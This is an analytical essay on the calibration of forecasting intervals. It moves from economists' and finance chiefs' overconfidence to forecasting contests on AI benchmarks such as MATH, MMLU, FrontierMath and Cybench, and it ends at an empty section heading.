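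Coverage would have been higher in a calmer decade. But everyone had access to past share prices, and an interval based on the usual variation in annual returns would have been much wider than the typical answer.

A follow-up study extended the data to 2018, with 14,800 forecasts from more than 2,800 people. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* reports that the finance chiefs were even more overconfident than in the original study. They learned somewhat from their misses, widening their ranges afterward, but not enough to correct their overconfidence.

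### Objections to the findings

The survey's coarse bins can't explain Campbell and Moore's gap, since a calibrated economist's probabilities match the frequencies for wide and narrow bins alike. But the bins do affect estimates of the standard deviation. Researchers often assume that the open-ended bins at the top and bottom are as wide as the others, which can make economists who expect an extreme result look more certain than they are. Economists also round their answers, but *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) finds that this contributes little to their inaccuracy.

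Revised data are a bigger difficulty, because statistical agencies keep revising output figures long after they first publish them. A forecast can be right on the first figure and wrong on a later one. Clements uses the second-release figures, available two quarters after the quarter they measure, while Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, score inflation forecasts against the first release.

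Whether forecasts are scored against the first published figures or today's revised ones matters most for forecasts made near the end of the year. Suppose fourth-quarter forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and later revisions add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined standard deviation is 0.39, more than 50% larger. For a two-year forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same revisions add only 2%. Scoring against today's figures could therefore hide much of the economists' excess caution late in the year, but would barely change the overconfidence measured in their early forecasts.

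Revisions can also move an outcome into another bin, which would happen to about a quarter of outcomes with one-point bins and the same illustrative revisions. But some outcomes would move into the most likely bin while others moved out of it. If errors follow a bell curve, a calibrated economist with 53% confidence would still be right about 49% of the time, far above 23%. Narrower bins would make the effect larger.

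The oldest answers also need care because, as Clements notes, the output question before the third quarter of 1981 was about growth unadjusted for inflation, and some early inflation questions did not refer to the usual years. Clements and Del Negro use later data. Anyone who scores the survey from 1968 onwards has to match each answer to the right variable and year, and mistakes would look like overprecision.

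Recessions raise a different problem, because a few enormous errors can dominate an average of squared errors. Del Negro and his co-authors found the same pattern when they left out the pandemic, although the amount of long-range overconfidence changed, particularly for inflation. Leaving out every recession would go too far, because an 80% interval for growth is supposed to allow for the chance of one. Removing the bad years afterwards would make almost any forecaster look cautious. Forty years of data aren't enough to tell whether economists gave recessions too little probability or lived through an unlucky run of them.

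Finally, economists may not report what they believe. An economist at a bank may get more attention for a bold forecast than for one near the consensus. The survey publishes answers anonymously, which weakens this incentive, though some panel members may submit the forecasts they have already given clients. But a wish to stand out explains an unusual central forecast better than a narrow distribution around it.

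Broer and Kohlhas tested several incentive explanations against the inflation forecasts. They found that individual economists revised their forecasts too much, which a wish to stand out could explain. But the economists also overreacted to some public information and underreacted to other public information, which the incentive models did not predict.

Overconfidence in one's own information can produce both results. An economist who overrates their private evidence overreacts to it. If they also underrate what their colleagues know, they misread public signals that reflect their colleagues' views, such as the previous consensus forecast. Adam, Kuang and Xie reach a similar explanation in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, after separating each revision into a response to public information and a remainder. The panel overreacted to the remainder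 for almost every variable and forecast length.

### Does averaging repair coverage?

The Philadelphia Fed publishes the average of the panel's bin probabilities. The variance of this combined distribution equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the economists' central forecasts. If every economist states a standard deviation of 1 and their central forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.12. Averaging helps early forecasts because it widens the distribution and because the consensus is usually more accurate than a typical economist.

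Averaging the individual distributions is unlikely to widen them enough, because it adds only 12% to the width, while errors are 1.4 to 2 times as large as stated. To widen the distribution by a factor of 1.4, the variance of the central forecasts would have to equal the average stated variance. Later in the year, the individual distributions are already too wide, so averaging makes the mismatch worse. Clements left the combined distribution's standard deviation out of his comparison for that reason.

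A larger panel improves accuracy only modestly. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Weitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the survey's output forecasts with those of finance chiefs. The finance chiefs disagreed about three times as much and made larger individual errors, but their average forecast was about as accurate as the professionals'. Doubling the crowd reduced the consensus error by about 11% (an elasticity of −0.17). The reduction would have been 29% if everyone's errors had been independent and unbiased, but averaging can't remove errors that people share.

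An alternative is to correct the distributions directly. Han and Budescu, in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, developed an algorithm that adjusts a whole distribution with a single parameter, and illustrated it with the European survey. The American evidence suggests that early forecasts need widening and late ones need narrowing, so the adjustment would have to depend on how far ahead the forecast looks.

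Another approach is to ignore forecasters' stated uncertainty and set the interval's width from past errors, as the Federal Reserve does for its own economic projections. About 70% of historical outcomes fell within one root mean squared error of the forecast, close to the 68% that a normal distribution implies. But this method needs a long series of errors in forecasting the same quantity. Economists have decades of such errors for inflation, while a benchmark may saturate, with scores too close to the maximum to separate systems, before forecasters have collected more than two or three errors.

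## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks since 2021

One of the first attempts to build a record of forecasting errors on AI benchmarks began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four AI benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest stayed open until the end of September 2021, so forecasts were made at least nine months before the first outcome.

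Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems without answer choices, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures how often a system correctly classifies images altered to fool it.

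Hypermind combined the probability distributions that forecasters gave for each question. The same crowd therefore gave several intervals, each with its own outcome, which makes the contest a better test of calibration than a survey about a single score. The average payout was modest, though, at about $20 per question, because 60 to 70 people shared each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool, which covered all four dates.

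### The first round and the Minerva jump

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. The two vision results were some way from the middle of their distributions, but forecasters had given those scores a reasonable probability. With four independent 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more outcomes only about 5% of the time.

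The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day that determined the outcome. If Google had released it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly optimistic. The crowd would then have missed only one of the four outcomes, and a calibrated forecaster who gives four 90% intervals misses at least one about a third of the time.

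So how well the forecasters did in the first round depends heavily on one release date. But even with a different date, they would have underestimated how fast MATH scores would rise. They expected 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Minerva almost reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

Hypermind's website may have made some intervals too narrow, because on certain questions it capped the standard deviation forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later helped write AI Digest's survey, complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result without the cap. On MATH, he had not reached the cap. He wanted to combine several distributions, which the site did not allow, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he had been able to.

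That result would have been hard to include in a 90% interval. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had given a one-in-ten chance to a sudden jump on MATH, spread evenly over scores from 20% to 60%, and put the rest of the probability below 20%. The 95th percentile would have been 40%, well short of the actual 50.3%. To include 50.3%, the forecaster would have had to give the jump at least about a one-in-five chance. There was at least one precedent for such a jump. On LAMBADA, an earlier benchmark in which a system predicts missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

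Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. They forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. A capped interface and small prizes therefore can't fully explain the miss on MATH.

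It is less clear how AI researchers would have done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the experiment as evidence that both experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the evidence for experts in the first round is anecdotal. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) explains that the expert "forecasts" he had in mind came from informal hallway conversations. He had found the crowd's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high himself, but had not written down a distribution that anyone could score.

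### The second round

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023, along with his reasoning. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th.

The two outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. Both were between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and so inside his central 50% intervals as well as his 80% intervals. For a calibrated forecaster, two independent outcomes both fall inside the 50% intervals a quarter of the time. For a forecaster whose intervals are much too wide, this happens more often. The result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to tell whether Steinhardt was calibrated or his intervals were much too wide.

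In his published reasoning about MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible improvements, including better prompting, larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each would add. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The new record came from a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which researchers had trained further on mathematical problems. Steinhardt attributed 11 points of the improvement to a larger and better-trained model and 8 to training on step-by-step solutions, and subtracted 1 because the new model had seen less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. He had anticipated most of these factors and their approximate sizes, but had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data too, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects.

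Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site with thousands of active members, had a collective forecast similar to Steinhardt's on the same date, but they expected slightly faster progress. Steinhardt judged their forecast slightly better than his, because he had underestimated progress on MMLU by more than he had overestimated it on MATH.

Hypermind's forecasters did worse, although their questions closed almost a month later and they could read Steinhardt's forecasts before answering. Their distribution for MATH was narrower than his and contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their July median for MMLU, 72.5%, was too low even given what was public, since Steinhardt had pointed out that month that combining Minerva with Chinchilla, another existing model, would already give 74.2%.

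In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a participant suggested two reasons: Hypermind's traders were less well informed, and the site displayed the current record next to each question, which may have drawn uninformed forecasters towards it. The same person had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A benchmark's next record may be partly determined before anyone publishes it, as a year's growth figure is by November. But economists can see data for the quarters that are already over, while most forecasters can't see an unreleased model.

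Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces the wording of Hypermind's eligibility rules. A model counted even if the public could not use it, as long as its developers had officially reported the score and had not trained it specifically on MMLU's data.

Metaculus's members could keep revising their forecasts, so a final forecast could be accurate because the result was already public. In Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the middle half of the final distribution for June 2023 ran from 85.6% to 87.9%, which contained the result of 86.4%, but OpenAI had already published that figure in March. In Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the final distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, just above the result of 69.6%.

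This small miss may have been due more to the rules than to the pace of progress. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which would have raised the score to the upper 70s. That higher score did not count because the method relied on training data that the rules excluded, but some forecasters may have expected it to count.

### What happened to the 2024 and 2025 questions

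There appears to be no public scoring of Hypermind's forecasts for 2024 and 2025. Metaculus's parallel questions for MATH and MMLU closed on 29 June 2025 but were not resolved immediately. The nearest substitute is another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which covered the record by 1 January 2025 and resolved at 94.8%.

Hypermind's original forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which was apparently more than 40 points too low, though the platforms may have had different rules on whether a system could use a calculator. When Metaculus closed its question, the crowd gave a 50% chance that the result would fall between 92.9% and 97.2%, and it fell near the middle of that range. Forecasting near the end, with the record already above 90%, was far easier than forecasting in 2021, so this comparison does not show that people became better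 calibrated.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022, between the first two Hypermind outcomes. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast hundreds of quantities and events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, then tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. For numerical questions, they collected several percentiles, including the 5th and 95th, which *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses to estimate growth in spending on AI.

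The questions on MATH and MMLU asked about 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters changed their MATH forecasts dramatically between the first stage and the last. Their initial 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they had run out of time. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, possibly because they had heard about Minerva. A forecaster who does not know the current record can give an interval that is far too low without being poor at judging uncertainty.

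By the final stage, the experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Steinhardt's median for 2024 was nearly the same, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance to a score above the experts' 95th percentile, 25% to one above the superforecasters', and only 7% to one above Steinhardt's. On MMLU, the crowd gave a 30% chance to a score above the experts' 95th percentile and 50% to one above the superforecasters'. If the crowd was right, all of these 95th percentiles were too low, except perhaps Steinhardt's.

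The forecasts fared slightly better than that against the actual outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what happened. Besides MATH and MMLU, it covers QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

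| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures imply interval coverage if each is the probability the group gave to a result at least as high as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, at least as early. An 80% interval then misses the outcome whenever the figure is below 10%, so the superforecasters' 80% intervals would have contained one of the four outcomes (QuALITY), and the experts' would have contained three. With 90% intervals, where the limit is 5%, the superforecasters would have missed only the Olympiad outcome, and the experts would have missed none.

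The superforecasters' jump from one success to three shows how fragile such counts are. MATH at 9.3% and MMLU at 7.2% fall just outside an 80% interval. The averages use more information than the counts. Over many questions, a calibrated group's figures would average 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, an average as low as 9.7% would occur about 0.1% of the time, and one as low as 24.6% about 4% of the time. But benchmark outcomes are correlated. If these four were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 10% and 25%, and the experts' result would be unremarkable.

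Forecasters in the tournament also made large errors in the opposite direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts, who had been closer on AI, were further off on both. Forecasters who generally underrated technology or simply expected no change would not have made these errors.

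Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. It was weakly better than predicting no change but no better than extending the trend.

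This comparison is less damaging to benchmark forecasters than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. MATH scores rose quickly, so a forecast of no change made in the autumn of 2022 would have been almost 20 points too low by the following June.

### Metaculus's broader record

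Metaculus has far more resolved questions about AI than Hypermind or the XPT, though many are not about benchmarks. In 2023, Metaculus's own researchers analysed 152 of its resolved AI questions, 64 with a yes-or-no answer and 88 that asked for a number or date. The topics included funding, legislation and hardware as well as AI capabilities.

On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.207. Metaculus counts the squared error for only one of the two outcomes, so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 here instead of the 0.5 it scored in the geopolitical tournament. Brier scores depend on how predictable the events are, so a score close to 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The data are therefore compatible with good calibration,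 but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

For numerical questions, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a distribution as a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold (such as "will the value be below 60?") and averages the Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, a 44% improvement on the 0.172 earned by spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. That baseline is easy to beat, since anyone who knows a benchmark's current record can rule out much of the range.

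Metaculus also publishes a second forecast that gives more weight to members with good records and pushes the combined probabilities towards the extremes. This forecast scored 0.182 on yes-or-no questions, better than the ordinary crowd, and 0.103 on numerical questions, slightly worse than the crowd. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that pushing its forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse. A similar adjustment had improved the Good Judgment Project's probabilities for political events, but it seems to have been a mistake for ranges of AI outcomes. This fits the laboratory finding that people are more overprecise when they give ranges.

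The other analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), separates benchmark questions from the rest. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's final distribution at which each outcome fell.

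Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread evenly, as they should be for a calibrated forecaster. But errors in opposite directions had cancelled out, as they do in Hamill's example. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It may also have overestimated economic measures.

Forecasts that were too optimistic were often far off. When an outcome fell below the median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only one in five of those outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile. Prieto did not think that publishing a paper one day earlier or later would have reversed the biggest surprises.

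About 70% of the forecasts gave the actual outcome more probability than an even spread would have. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities can fall well short of 100% on this measure. For the sum of two dice, such a forecaster would beat an even spread over the eleven possible totals only two-thirds of the time, because the outer totals are rarer than an even spread implies. The average score was well below Metaculus's average for all numerical questions, but many of these AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site.

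Prieto also tested whether accuracy fell as the time between a question's closing and its resolution grew. He found no decline, even after allowing for question type. The 95% interval for the effect was −0.002 to 0.002 score points per unit of time. If the unit was a day, that is up to 0.7 points per year in either direction, about as large as the average score of 0.701. The test rules out a very steep decline, but a forecast made two years ahead could still be substantially worse than one made a year ahead. The test also measures overall accuracy, and intervals can lose coverage without much change in a score that depends on where their centres lie.

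### Few surprises, many misses

Hypermind's language and vision forecasts have reported assessments for six outcomes, four from 2022 and two from 2023. Three fell outside the crowd's distribution or its 90% interval. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated crowd would have three or more such misses less than 2% of the time. Adding Samotsvety's forecast and the superforecasters' results from the XPT makes the record look worse, but much of what they add is the same surprise counted again.

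The misses probably reflect about three separate surprises, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and even these were part of one long run of faster progress than people expected. Minerva alone accounts for the first miss on MATH, Samotsvety's low forecast and the superforecasters' first answers in the XPT. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that Hypermind missed in 2023, and a descendant of GPT-4 set the MATH record on the same date. The MATH, MMLU and QuALITY results in the XPT all measure language models in the two years after the forecasts. The Olympiad gold came later, but it also depended on progress in mathematical reasoning.

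Nearly all the benchmark forecasts that missed were too low. This suggests that the intervals were centred too low, because intervals that were merely too narrow would have missed in both directions. In the XPT, all four AI outcomes were higher than either group considered most likely, and Hypermind's three clear misses were all too low. The sharpest contrast is between Hypermind and Metaculus, which forecast the same MMLU score in the summer of 2022 with much the same information. Metaculus's forecast was centred higher, and its interval easily contained the result.

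For the first MATH question, the forecasters needed an interval with a long upper tail, which would have kept slow progress as the central expectation while allowing a real chance of a sudden jump. A symmetrical interval around their 12.7% forecast would have had to run from −25% to 50.3%, with about half of it below the existing record. Moving the centre up by 10 points would not have been enough. For MMLU in the same year, an upper end 10.4 points above the forecast would have been enough, and the cap on standard deviations may partly explain why the interval fell short.

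In practice, an interval's centre and width are hard to separate, because a forecaster who is unsure how fast scores will rise should give a wider interval. Soll and colleagues found that people often leave out this kind of uncertainty, and Metaculus's overconfidence on its worst numerical questions also suggests a problem with width. But the direction of the errors matters when correcting a benchmark interval, and on this record the misses were at the upper end. Extending both ends of an 80% interval by 10 points adds 20 to its interval score when the outcome is inside, while extending only the upper end adds 10.

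## A survey that collected 80% intervals for 2025 benchmarks

Hypermind and Metaculus combined their forecasters' distributions, so their results reveal little about individuals' ranges. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the most direct test so far because it collected individuals' 80% intervals for five benchmarks. About 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, so at first sight the forecasters appear very well calibrated.

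### Who answered

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked for forecasts of scores as of 31 December 2025, eleven to thirteen months ahead. Binksmith and colleagues promoted it on Twitter, AI Digest's mailing list and their own networks. A few well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have attracted some of their followers. The organisers had 421 respondents after filtering the data. All questions were optional, and the survey offered good forecasters a possible place on a leaderboard.

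Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Their views were also unusual. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

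People who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they did not forecast noticeably better or worse. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the rest (higher is better). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

### Coverage on the five benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks are new here. RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the code the AI system starts with, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so scores can exceed 1. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

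| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

Together, 557 of the 684 valid intervals contained the outcome, or 81.4%.

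The OSWorld figure is probably out of date. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, but the appendix with the coverage figures still has the old score and doesn't mention a recalculation. The higher score seems to be right. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which used AI Digest as its source, settled on the range from 70% to 80%, and a trader there cited an official result of 72.5%.

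The correction probably lowers coverage, because it moves the outcome further from the median forecast. Respondents had also seen that human testers completed 72.4% of the tasks, so anyone who ended their range at the human level would have included 66.3% but missed 72.6%. Still, the pooled figure would not change much. It would be about 77% if OSWorld's true coverage were only 60%, and it is 80.4% without OSWorld.

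The median forecasts were also much better than Hypermind's. Nearly all the misses in the earlier contests were too low, but here the respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified by 7 points. Some argued that AI companies were optimising their models for this benchmark, and others that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was also too high, predicting 85% by mid-2025, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

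But good coverage was fairly easy to achieve on these questions. Suppose someone knew only the current record (the starting score in the table) and the maximum score, and spread their probability evenly between them. For RE-Bench, the maximum used here is 1.82, the average of the estimated ceilings for the seven tasks.

| Benchmark | 80% interval from an even spread | Middle of the range | Outcome |
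|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.72 to 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.5% to 95.5% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 41.5% to 93.5% | 67.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 32% to 92% | 62% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 12% to 90% | 51% | 40.7% |

All five of these crude intervals contain the outcome. The middle of the range was closer than the respondents' median on three benchmarks, though much further off on FrontierMath. The rule benefits from hindsight and would fail badly on a question that lasted a month, but it shows that coverage near 80% didn't require much skill in 2025. The respondents' intervals were more useful than these only if they were much narrower, and Epoch AI's coverage figures do not include widths.

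### Five outcomes and a self-chosen sample

The 81% coverage figure comes from 684 intervals but only five outcomes, so the intervals are not independent. Treating each benchmark's coverage as a single observation also gives an average of 81%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 if all the intervals were independent. Average coverage anywhere from the low 70s to about 90% would therefore fit the data. Even the 9-point margin is too narrow, because scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together.

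The total also doesn't show how the successes were spread across respondents. Nearly all of them may have got four out of five, as calibrated forecasters would on average. Or four-fifths may have given very wide ranges that always contained the outcome, and the rest very narrow ranges that never did, in which case nobody was calibrated. Each respondent's record would help tell these cases apart, although five outcomes per person would still be very few.

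The 80% intervals were optional, and on each benchmark between 36% and 39% of the people who answered added a valid one. Those who did had probably thought about probabilities before, and everyone in the survey had already chosen to spend time forecasting AI. Other people's intervals might well be worse calibrated.

### The same people on revenue and public concern

The survey also asked for intervals on two quantities other than benchmark scores. One was the combined annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of 111 intervals contained it. The other was the percentage of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls. The median forecast was 2%, the outcome was about 0.6%, and 73.0% of 111 intervals contained it.

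Including both questions reduces the pooled coverage to 77.5%, which is still respectable. But the range from 58% to 87% is surprisingly wide, given that the respondents came from the same group and answered in the same format at about the same time. They presumably weren't worse at judging uncertainty on the revenue question, so most of the variation must come from where the outcomes happened to fall. With a less favourable set of five benchmarks, the headline figure could easily have been 70%.

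The questions on revenue and Cybench had the lowest coverage of the seven, and the organisers had given respondents a starting value that was too low for both. The revenue baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was probably about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to about 3.4 times the baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of almost $22 billion, and the outcome would have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times.

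The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple. Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year, so this confusion was probably not the main problem.

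### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

The survey told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would give 72% if added to 45%, so the wrong baseline could account for about half of the 20-point error.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and suggests two other reasons. Some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since a model that does well on hacking tasks invites scrutiny. But Anthropic did report a high score. The 82% came from its Claude Opus 4.5 model, according to Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey.

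Companies' reluctance to publish was a weak reason for a low upper end. The question was about the best score by any eligible system, so secrecy would have kept the score down only if every company with a strong model had withheld its results. A respondent who took that possibility seriously had much more reason to lower the bottom of their interval than the top.

### Before and after o3

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old, jumped from 2% to about 24%. Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, counts 138 ranked respondents who forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, so the survey accidentally recorded how people respond to a sudden jump in scores.

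Before o3 was announced, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10%, roughly 30 points below the eventual 40.7%. The record passed that forecast a year early. After the announcement, the median was about 50%, roughly 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was close to the result because it combined a group of forecasts that were far too low with a larger group that were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed the day before the announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have been the worst of the five.

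The 76.5% coverage also combines the two periods, so it is consistent with very different levels of coverage before o3. If the people who gave intervals were split between the periods in the same proportion as the ranked respondents, about 44 answered before o3 and 88 after. In that case, if all 88 later intervals contained the outcome, only about 13 of the 44 earlier ones did, or 30%. If 80% of the later ones did, then so did about 70% of the earlier ones, which would be impressive for people whose central forecasts were so low.

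The later forecasts were too high, apparently because forecasters gave too much weight to a single dramatic result. Epoch AI's reviewer, who in May 2025 had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, admits to the same mistake. Manifold's small market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* replaced an earlier one whose answer ranges o3 had made obsolete. When it closed in February, its traders were also bullish, giving a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%.

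The starting score was also uncertain. OpenAI reported about 25% from its own testing of o3, and the survey's 24% was the organisers' best guess at what o3 would score within their cost limits. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the final outcome, measured o3 at no more than about 19%. A respondent who expected a gain of 26 points would have forecast 45% from a starting score of 19%, instead of 50% from 24%.

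People who answered later did better on the leaderboard, which covered the whole survey. Lifland reports that the respondent in 16th place overall was 14th among those who forecast after o3, so only two of the top 16 had forecast before it. If timing had made no difference, we would expect about five.

### Carlini's 90% ranges

Five days before AI Digest opened its survey, Carlini (2024) posed about 30 questions to readers in *You should forecast the future of AI*. Half were yes-or-no questions, and the other half asked for the 90% ranges that later showed little overlap.

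Carlini could detect overconfidence years before the outcomes because ranges that don't overlap can't all be right. Suppose ten people forecast the share of human contestants that an AI system will beat. Four of them say 40% to 60%, three say 65% to 80%, and three say 85% to 95%. At most four of them can be right, so this group's coverage can't exceed 40%. On Carlini's question about a programming contest, the maximum was about 50%.

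A low ceiling on one question doesn't prove much, since calibrated people will occasionally disagree that badly, but it can't happen often. If everyone's 90% ranges were calibrated, an average of 10% would miss. At least half the ranges could then miss on no more than a fifth of the questions, because a larger share would push the average above 10%. Carlini found overconfidence on all his questions, so low ceilings were probably far more common than that.

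The method can detect miscalibration but can't rule it out. Ten people who all answer "10% to 20%" have a ceiling of 100%, but if the outcome is 50%, they are all wrong. The method also can't identify which people are overprecise. In the example above, the three people who said 85% to 95% may have had excellent reasons for their answer.

Nobody appears to have published scores for the answers, and even the earlier questions are about 2027. Carlini offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their predictions and tell them how accurate they had been. He didn't expect waiting to improve many participants' results on the programming question, because o3 had probably already beaten more than 90% of human contestants, so any range that ended below 90% was probably too low from the start.

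### Can both results be right?

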